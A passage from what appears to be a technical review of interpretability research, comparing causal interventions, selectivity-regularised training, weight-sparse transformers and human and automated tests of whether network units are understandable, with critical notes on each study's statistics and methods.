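Deletion does not detect leakage inside the concept units either, because it removes the leaked information along with the concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that detects this leakage by scrambling the concepts so that the units no longer match their names. Any accuracy above chance then comes from something other than the concepts' meaning. The label-free bottleneck, whose units learn from CLIP's ratings, leaked strongly in this test because its final layer could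 predict the class from the units' graded values.

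## What causal interventions show

Deleting units from a trained network shows how much the network depends on them, but not whether it needed to develop such units. To measure dependence, researchers intervene on the trained network's units by ablation, activation patching or steering. To test whether the network needed to develop them, researchers change a property of the units during training, for example by discouraging them from favouring one class of image, and then compare whole networks.

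Suppose three units in a network all detect wheels. Switching off one of them changes little because the other two still detect wheels, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need wheel detectors. A large drop in accuracy can mislead too. The later layers were trained to use the unit's signal, so removing it lowers accuracy even if a network trained without such a unit would have done just as well. Leavitt and Morcos therefore argue that ablation cannot show whether a network has to learn a property. Changing the property in training avoids both problems, but it alters every unit at once and doesn't show what any one of them does.

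### Removing units that match a concept

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) added ablation to Network Dissection. They set units to zero in the last convolutional layer of an ordinary image classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene, without retraining it. For each scene, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new pictures. The table gives the results for ski resorts. In the middle column, the network only has to tell ski resorts from other scenes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

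| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts lowered accuracy on that scene to 64.0%. Network Dissection had matched those units to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Averaged across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on it to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

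The labels of the ski resort units make sense, but the researchers chose those units for their importance and looked up the labels afterwards, so the example doesn't show how often a unit with a good label is important. A comparison across the whole layer comes closer to showing this. Units that ranked among the four most important for many scenes had a higher IoU than units that did so for one scene or none. Concept match was therefore some guide to causal role in this ordinary network. The same might not hold after training for IoU, which could raise the score of units that the network hardly uses.

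Bau and colleagues tested concept match more directly on a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. In a generator of church scenes, they switched off the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The label "tree" therefore described what these units did, though other units must have produced the remaining trees.

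Forcing 20 units labeled "door" to high activity added doors to buildings, most easily where there was already a window. It almost never added a door to the sky or a tree. Someone who knew only the label would predict a door in every case, because the label describes the effect but not the conditions under which it occurs.

### Four scores for ten units

Bocini's master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025), scored ten units of a CLIP network from 0 to 1 on four properties. One of them, selectivity, measures how well a unit's activity separates pictures of its concept from other pictures. Another, causal impact, measures how much the 640 numbers CLIP uses to represent a picture change when the unit's activity is set to zero or doubled. A third, robustness, measures how steady the unit's activity stays when noise, shuffling or small adversarial changes distort the picture.

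For human consistency, 110 people typed what they saw in pictures that strongly activated the unit, and the score is the share of answers that named the concept. Some of these pictures were feature visualisations instead of photographs. Here are five of the ten units:

| Unit | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 |
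| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 |

The four scores barely agree, with every pairwise correlation between −0.20 and 0.11. But with only ten units, even a correlation of 0.6 could arise by chance, so these results can't rule out a moderate relationship. Bocini had also picked units that were already highly selective, which left little variation in selectivity that could correlate with the other scores.

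Units with near-perfect selectivity ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 in causal impact and from 0.20 to 0.87 in human consistency, so near-perfect selectivity guaranteed little about a unit's other scores. The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76. This is probably an error, because the thesis's own table of scores gives a correlation of about 0.02.

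The causal score is also limited because it measures how far CLIP's output moves but not in which direction. A "fire" unit that pushed the output toward "carpet" would score just as well. The CB-SAE steering tests were stricter in this respect because they compared the output with the label.

### Turning selectivity up and down

The founding experiment of the second kind is *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). Many researchers had treated class-selective units, which respond mainly to one class of image, as the key to understanding how a network works. Ablation studies gave conflicting results on whether these units matter. Leavitt and Morcos instead added selectivity to the training loss, so they could control its level and measure the effect on accuracy.

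They computed a selectivity index for each unit:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The loss was

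$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha \, \overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average index, first over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The single number α works as a dial. Positive values reward selectivity, negative values penalise it, and zero gives ordinary training. The output layer was exempt, since it has to be selective in order to name a class. For each setting, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

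On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, reducing selectivity made a ResNet18 more accurate. With α at −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity was a third of its ordinary level, and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. Accuracy dropped below the ordinary level only when α was set below −3.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers could make a ResNet20 about 2.5 times less selective without reducing its accuracy, and about 20 times less selective with a loss of roughly two percentage points. A third network, similar to VGG16, lost half a point when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level.

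On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest increase in selectivity tested lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. The damage doesn't seem to come from units staying silent on nearly all images, which can also produce a high selectivity index. At a setting where accuracy had already dropped, most units were still active on at least 80% of images.

These experiments test whether selectivity is useful to a network, not whether people can understand the network. Nobody in the study tried to describe a unit or predict its activity, so a network with α at 5 might be easy to understand even if it performs poorly.

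Class selectivity also differs from concept match. Suppose a wheel unit has an average activity of 1 on five of ten classes, all vehicles, and 0 on the other five. Its selectivity index is only 0.38, even though "wheel" describes it perfectly. In the scene classifier, the units that mattered to many classes matched concepts best, and such units tend to have a low index. Penalising selectivity may therefore leave useful concept units in place, or even encourage them.

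*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests that selectivity matters early in training. Many class-selective units appeared in the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and using a penalty to suppress them from the start lowered accuracy throughout training. When the researchers removed the penalty after those first epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. They set α to −20, a much stronger penalty than the one at which ResNet18 began to lose accuracy on Tiny ImageNet in the earlier study, so the two studies may not conflict. Testing a milder penalty in the same early epochs would show whether they do.

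### Checking that selectivity had not just moved

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its axes, as in the rotation experiment, which would hide its selectivity in mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

The first test compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other reversible linear mixing. If training had only hidden the selectivity by rotating it across units, a low-selectivity network should resemble an ordinary network as closely as it resembles another low-selectivity network. On Tiny ImageNet, it resembled the ordinary network less at every penalty strength except the mildest, and the difference grew with the penalty.

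They then searched each layer for the mixtures of units with the highest possible selectivity. This upper limit fell as the penalty grew, which again suggests that the training removed selectivity instead of moving it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the limit was nearly the same at every penalty setting, so mixtures of units near the output could still be about as selective as in an ordinary network. The results therefore support the claim that networks can do without much of the selectivity in single units and some of the selectivity in mixtures of units in earlier layers, but not that they can do without selectivity altogether.

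### A causal gain that a unit score missed

In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) report a causal change with no change in the unit score, which is the reverse of inflation.

Topographic training is loosely modelled on the brain, where cells with similar jobs often lie close together. It places the units of a layer on an imaginary grid and penalises neighbours for having different weights:

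$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring units, and $w_i$ is the list of weights of unit $i$. The loss has no term for concepts or classes. Ranka and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, on 100 classes of photographs. They used three penalty strengths, with three random starts for each.

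Each unit's purity ranges from 0, for equal activity on every class, to 1, for activity on one class only. Average purity was 0.234 after ordinary training and 0.236 with the strongest penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The causal test used 20 randomly chosen classes and, for each class, the 16 units it activated most. The activity of those units was copied from a picture of the class into the model's run on a picture of something else. The resulting change in the model's output was then divided by the change from copying the activity of 16 random units.

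| Penalty strength | Effect of top 16 units relative to random units | Average grid distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

The two results are compatible. Suppose an ordinary network spreads its evidence for dogs over 100 units, and training concentrates it in 16 units that also respond to several other things. Each unit is as mixed as before, so its purity stays the same, but patching those 16 now has a larger effect. A single-unit score cannot detect this because it doesn't measure how the units work together.

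The evidence for such a concentration is only moderate. Ranka and colleagues call their sets of units "topographic clusters", but they chose the units by activity, not position. With the strongest penalty, the units were 6.1% closer together than in the ordinary network. With the weaker penalty, they were not reliably closer, yet the ratio had already risen to 2.27, so spatial clustering can't explain the whole gain.

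Each setting had only three networks, and comparing the averages of those networks gives p = 0.082 for the gain. The headline figure of p < 0.0001 comes from treating the 60 combinations of class and random start as independent. Testing more networks would settle whether the gain is due to chance.

Patching the most active units changes activity the most, which is probably why the ratio was 1.68 even in the ordinary network. If topographic training widened the gap between the most active units and the rest, the ratio would rise even if the circuit were no better organised. A high ratio also does not show that patching the 16 units is enough to change the model's answer, although the paper calls them "causally sufficient". In a smaller network, the highest ratio at any setting was 1.42.

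The flat purity score counts only the 100 classes, so it would miss a unit that had become a clean detector of fur or wheels. The paper also reports that SAEs needed 11% fewer active units to describe the network trained with the strongest penalty. That result is hard to use because the paper describes SAEs limited to 32 active units at a time but reports averages above 1,100.

### Models with very few connections

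In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each unit could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then intervened on the sparse models and on ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

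The interventions used 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons or similarly small components) that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activity. Those nodes and the connections between them formed the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in the ordinary models.

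Circuit size counts connections, and sparse training directly reduces how many there are. Suppose four nodes feed three others. In an ordinary model, all twelve connections count toward circuit size, including those that hardly matter, because the algorithm removes nodes, not individual connections. A sparse model might have only four connections, so the count would fall even if both circuits worked in the same way. Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

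Their other tests depend less on the count. The circuits could do the tasks on their own, and removing just their nodes from a full sparse model severely damaged its performance. The researchers also chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, working out what its parts did. One circuit determined how many brackets should close a list. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and used a high average as a sign of a nested list.

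If this explanation is right, the average should become diluted in a very long list, and the model should close too few brackets. Nobody had built this prediction into the training. The full model did make that mistake, and the size of the internal signal closely tracked the errors. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a 16-fold reduction in connections, although this one covers only one circuit.

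Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on simple English tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, then presented four lines of evidence that the circuits misrepresent how the full models work. This could happen because the search procedure rewards any small set of nodes that gets the answers right with everything else frozen, even though the full model may get them right in a different way. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test.

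Other comparisons also give reasons for caution. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) draws the main conclusion in its title from one transformer design, studied at five levels of sparsity with three random starts. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. Ordinary neurons may also be a better baseline than many researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe circuits as sparsely as SAE units do.

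Computing power limits the method in any case, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and computed

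$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight restored by the rule} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss without the weight} - \text{normal loss}}$$

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.75, the minimum needed to pass. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

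| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because those models have the same design and were trained on the same stories. The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, so sparsity does not raise them automatically, and sparse training did not reward weights for fitting a short rule. The gap is therefore much better evidence than the count of connections. Part of the gap may arise because single weights in ordinary models have tiny effects that are hard to measure, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size.

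The percentages are less certain than the gap. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the percentages by up to 30 points. The test is also lenient toward rules that are too broad. If a weight matters only at "import", the rule "any Python keyword" recovers the whole effect and the opposite rule recovers nothing, so the broad rule passes. Rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

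Individual weights can still reveal detail that a unit's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers and could reasonably be labeled "digits", but some of its nine incoming weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that researchers could train models to raise the share of weights that pass. Doing so would make the comparison much less convincing, because most of the rules check for a particular token or its immediate neighbour. A model could score well by tying each weight to a few common tokens, even if no one could follow how the weights work together.

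## What human studies show

A language model can check a written rule about a unit against thousands of inputs, but it can't show whether a person understands the unit. The most direct way to find out is to show people inputs that activate the unit and ask them to predict its response to a new one. Most human studies of units in image models have used the same version of this test.

### The standard test

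On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side, the nine that activate it least. Two new pictures appear in the middle, one from each extreme. The participant has to pick the one that belongs with the strongly activating set. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this test to compare nine image classifiers. The models had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on from about a million to 400 million pictures. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and collected about 30 answers per unit from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

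People answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the two most recent designs did slightly worse. So bigger models and more training data had not made single units easier to predict.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's range of activity. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with pictures at about the 99th percentile of activity, which is still a strong response. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic visualisations instead of photographs. The units that people found easy in the first version were not reliably the easy ones in the harder versions.

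### An automated version of the test

Paying people to test every unit in a large network would cost far too much. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two pictures look to people. They open the paper by saying that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and they list training more interpretable networks as one purpose of the resulting score.

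The score estimates the probability of a correct choice:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,]\big)$$

Here $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the new pictures that activate the unit most and least, $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two sets of examples, and $s$ is the average similarity between a picture and a set. The function σ turns the result into a probability, and the constant α sets how quickly that probability rises. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

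The automated scores closely matched the human scores, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. Even a perfect automated score would have reached only about 0.82 across units, because the human answers were noisy. In two networks, the researchers also picked the 42 untested units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the standard test to 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

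The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. They also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its score was well above chance before training, when its weights were random. It rose steeply during the first pass through the data, then declined slowly as accuracy improved. Chance, a score of 0.5, is therefore the wrong baseline for measuring what training adds, because even in a network with random weights, the images that activate a unit most resemble one another.

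In the 2024 paper, the researchers did not train any network to raise the score. Training needs a version of the score that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, which they left for future work. Their results therefore don't show whether the score would still match human answers after such training. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier automated test with a different similarity model. The test matched human choices well only in the early layers of a ResNet-50. If agreement can weaken from one layer to another, it could also weaken when training changes the units.

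Training could, for example, make each unit's most extreme pictures share a background colour. DreamSim would score them as similar, and people might pass the standard test by matching colours, but they would still be unable to say what the unit does on ordinary pictures. A retest would need to include the harder questions as well as the original ones.

### Right answers without understanding

A human test can also give inflated scores. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often people answer the standard test correctly without useful examples of what activates the unit. They replaced the nine strongly activating pictures with pictures ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. Participants should then have been right about 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for a vision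 transformer (1,840 trials).

People can get these answers by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating pictures all show corn, and one of the new pictures shows corn, the other must be correct. The automated score allows the same shortcut. When the strongly activating set is uninformative, the two terms that contain $E^+$ roughly cancel, leaving $s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)$. This difference is positive whenever the new weak picture resembles the other weak pictures more than the new strong picture does.

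In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting each model's baseline reverses the ranking, because people scored 23 points above the baseline on the ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it on the transformer.

Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, though. Suppose people truly understand the unit in a share $k$ of trials, and in the rest do only as well as the baseline $b$. Their accuracy is then $k + (1-k)\,b$, so

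$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b}$$

This gives nearly equal scores of 0.575 for the ResNet-50 and 0.569 for the transformer. The control makes the original ranking unreliable, but it doesn't show that the reverse ranking is correct.

A regulariser could also raise human scores without improving anyone's understanding of what activates a unit, just by making the weakly activating pictures more alike. A comparison between two networks therefore needs a separate baseline for each.

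### Asking people where and what

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong picture to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers: two trained on labelled pictures (ViT-S and ViT-B), two on pictures alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two on pictures with text (CLIP and SigLIP). The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. All except ViT-S are similar in size.

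The tested units came from an SAE trained on each model's activity. The researchers chose the three units that mattered most to the classification of each of 559 pictures, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different units per model. Participants saw a synthetic picture and nine photographs that excite the unit, with heatmaps of where it fires in each photograph. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

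In the "where" task, participants clicked on the spot in a new picture where they thought the unit would fire. The researchers made a heatmap for that picture and found the clicked spot's percentile, $p$, which is the share of spots that are no hotter. They then rescaled it:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

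where $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the average heat. A click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest spot scores 1.

In the "what" task, participants described the unit in a short phrase. Plausibility is CLIP's rating of how well the phrase fits the parts of the nine photographs where the unit fires most. Phrases matched with the wrong unit have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement measures how similar people's phrases for the same unit are. The table shows the median scores, with "where" out of 100, and people's average confidence in their phrases, out of 5.

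| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the first three measures. Part of its lead on "where" depends on how the researchers made the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second to fourth. The researchers also picked units that matter for classifying pictures into standard categories, which may have favoured the two models trained on labels for such categories.

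DINOv2 inspired the most confidence but came last on both "where" and agreement, so relying on people's impressions can be misleading.

The paper's title refers to its finding that a model's ability on other tasks did not predict its human scores. For example, the correlation between "where" and classification accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. The automated scores for 835 models are better evidence. Their correlation with accuracy is about −0.5, which suggests that more accurate models have somewhat less predictable units.

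In the "where" task, the unit mattered in every new picture, so participants never had to say whether it would fire at all. A person could also do well by clicking on the most obvious object, and the researchers report no control with uninformative examples for this task. Random clicks have an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ rather than 0.5, where $p_\mu$ is the share of the picture that is cooler than average. This expected score is 0.45 if that share is 60% and 0.35 if it is 80%. The chance level therefore still varies between models and is lower for units that fire in a small area.

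### Compact activation and the human scores

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain the human scores. The strongest was locality, which they measured on each unit's heatmaps:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |x_i| \,/\, \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $x_i$ is the heat at pixel $i$ and $n$ is the number of pixels. $H$ is 0 when heat covers the picture evenly and 1 when it is all on one pixel. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The researchers propose training models for local activity to make them easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' filter loss already trains for something similar, but they never tested it on people.

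The 0.91 correlation should be treated with some caution because locality and the "where" score come from the same kind of heatmap. If the heatmap method works poorly on a model and scatters heat at random, the model's locality falls and good clicks get low "where" scores. The other two correlations are less vulnerable to this problem because neither plausibility nor agreement compares an answer with a heatmap, and agreement uses only people's phrases.

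The table allows a rough test of the proposal. DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features, unlike that of its predecessor, DINOv2. On "where", DINOv3 scored 79.6 against 71.0 for DINOv2, and it still led by 7.5 points under the second heatmap method. Agreement improved modestly, from 0.433 to 0.458. Plausibility barely changed, at 0.260 against 0.259, and which model scores higher depends on the grader. When the researchers used seven image-text models to score the phrases, DINOv3 and DINOv2 each scored higher with three of them and tied with the other.

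The gain was therefore largest on the measure closest to the trained property. Training for local activity may make it easier to point to where a unit fires without making it much easier to say what the unit responds to. We would expect this pattern if the proposal worked only in part, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

The six models differ in too many ways to settle the matter. DINOv2 and DINOv3, for example, divide pictures into patches of different sizes and were trained differently. The researchers also found that human scores rose with how closely a model's measure of broad similarity matched people's judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On "where", the correlation was 0.84. They acknowledge that such properties may vary together and that six models are too few to separate them. They also compared about eleven properties with the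 human scores, which increases the risk that one matches by chance.

Evidence from single units points the other way. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea, that people find a unit easier to understand when its activity peaks sharply in one place. Within the convolutional networks they studied, the correlation between the sharpness of a unit's activation maps and its human score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. People taking the standard test don't have to say where a unit fires, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, if compact activity generally made units easier to understand, some sign of it should have appeared in these correlations.

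The direct experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without a term for local activity, and test both versions with people. Colin and colleagues say the effect of such training on a model's ability needs direct testing.

### Models built to be interpretable

Three other studies tested methods designed to be understandable. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) studied image classifiers that explain their answers by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on a CLIP network and named each unit with the word closest to it in CLIP's representation. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) learned a rotation of an image-text model's axes, called CEDAR, that concentrates most of the information about each picture in a few axes.

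| Study | Task | Comparison | Prediction or appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pick the correct answer from four, using the model's explanations | Two networks with stored examples, two methods with heatmaps | Prediction of the model's answer, but only for the heatmap methods |
| Rao and colleagues | Rate whether a unit's top pictures share a concept and whether its name fits | 15 SAE units, 9 ordinary CLIP neurons | Appearance |
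| Kubaty and colleagues | Rate or select concept words and captions for a picture | CEDAR, a rival SAE, and versions without rotation or without sparsity | Appearance |

Two of the networks in Kim and colleagues' study, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use stored examples. ProtoPNet classifies a bird by adding up many matches between parts of its image and patches from training pictures, such as a similar wing. ProtoTree arranges the patches as a series of yes-or-no decisions. Participants saw four possible answers for the same bird, each with its explanation but no species name, and had to pick the correct one. Each study had 50 participants.

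When the model had classified the bird correctly, people found the right answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, both of which are designed to be interpretable. They did so 71.2% of the time with heatmaps, a standard explanation added afterwards to an ordinary network. Guessing would give 25%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the explanations took different forms and the researchers had to simplify both interpretable designs heavily. For example, ProtoTree can make up to ten decisions, and participants made only the last two.

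An explanation of the form "this wing looks like that wing" helps only if the parts the network scores as similar also look similar to people. The correlation between ProtoTree's similarity scores and people's ratings was 0.06, and ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant relationship with people's ratings either.

People also trusted explanations too easily. When shown a single wrong answer with its explanation, they accepted the answer 53.6% of the time for ProtoPNet, 62.8% for ProtoTree and 67.2% for the heatmaps. They still valued explanations, and on average would give them up only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. The heatmaps' overlap with the labelled objects (IoU) had no meaningful relationship with participants' choices, so it did not indicate how useful a heatmap was to them. This result concerns heatmaps of whole predictions, not single units.

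Rao and colleagues asked 22 people within their own organisation to rate units from 1 to 5. Each unit came with twelve images, the four that activated it most in each of three datasets. The raters found SAE units considerably more consistent than ordinary neurons, and their names generally more accurate. The researchers sampled units at random from groups with high, medium and low agreement between unit and name, so the result does not depend on hand-picked examples. SAE units in the low group scored poorly, so many units in the full SAE may have no clear meaning.

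The comparison of names is harder to interpret because the SAE units got their names from the new method and the neurons got theirs from CLIP-Dissect. Nobody rated both kinds of unit with names from the same method. Raters could also have given full marks to a name that was too broad, as they could with Network Dissection's labels.

Kubaty and colleagues ran three small studies with 23, 22 and 21 participants. In the first, people generally preferred CEDAR's list of five concept words for a picture to a list from a Matryoshka SAE. In the second, they chose the relevant words from a mixed list and picked more of CEDAR's. These results show that the words suited the pictures, but not that a person could predict when an axis will be active. A system that only named the objects in each picture might do just as well.

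The third study came closer to isolating the effect of the rotation. A language model wrote captions from three versions of the same image representation: the complete one, one with only a few of the original axes, and one with only a few axes after rotation. People rated the captions from the rotated version almost as highly as those from the complete one, while captions from the few original axes rarely described the picture. A few axes therefore kept much more information after rotation. The ratings did not measure whether each axis has a meaning that a person could use.

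### Putting people inside the optimisation

The studies above tested people after training. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used human performance to choose the model. They noted that researchers usually optimise a proxy for interpretability, such as how few parts a model has, and asked what would happen if people supplied the measure instead.

Their method looks for a model $M$ that maximises

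$$p(X \mid M)\; p(M)$$

where the first factor is high if the model is accurate enough on the data $X$, and the second is high if people can work out its predictions quickly. To measure speed, the researchers gave participants a model and an example and timed how long they took to say what the model would predict. The method first trains hundreds of sufficiently accurate models without involving anyone. It then tests one model on people, uses the result to estimate how similar models would do, and picks the most promising one to test next.

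The models in the human experiments were decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple questions. The participants were machine learning researchers, and the experiments tested ten trees on each of two datasets. Response times fell during both runs, by much more than practice alone seemed to explain.

The two runs led to different kinds of tree. For data on whether mushrooms are poisonous, the search arrived at a tree with the fewest decision points and the shortest paths. For census data on income, it arrived at one that used the fewest features, such as age or occupation. The search was guided only by people's response times and had no access to these properties. If this holds more widely, a regulariser that rewards one fixed property could improve interpretability on one dataset but not on another.

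The evidence for this is modest, since there was one run per dataset and the researchers themselves speak of trends. They found a related problem in larger simulations, where the best model by one common proxy sometimes ranked far down the list by another. They also found that measuring the right property on a few examples could pick a better model than measuring the wrong one precisely on many. This favours a small human study over an automated score that covers many examples but measures something else.

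Using people in the loop does not remove the risk of optimising the wrong thing. The score in this study rewards fast answers but not correct ones, so in principle a model that people misjudge quickly could score highest. The approach was also practical only because decision trees are simple enough to read. The researchers tested neural networks only in simulation, explaining them through small trees fitted around single examples. An earlier pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk failed because participants' speeds varied too much.

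### Comparing a network with its ordinary twin

To test whether an interpretability regulariser helps people, researchers need two networks that differ only in the regulariser, and participants who don't know which is which. Of the human studies discussed above, only the ratings of softmax linear units come close. Those raters judged how clear each unit's strongest responses looked but did not predict its behaviour. The Steerling study tested the concept library's word lists, not the model. None of the studies asked people to predict how units behave in both a regularised network and the same network trained without the regulariser.

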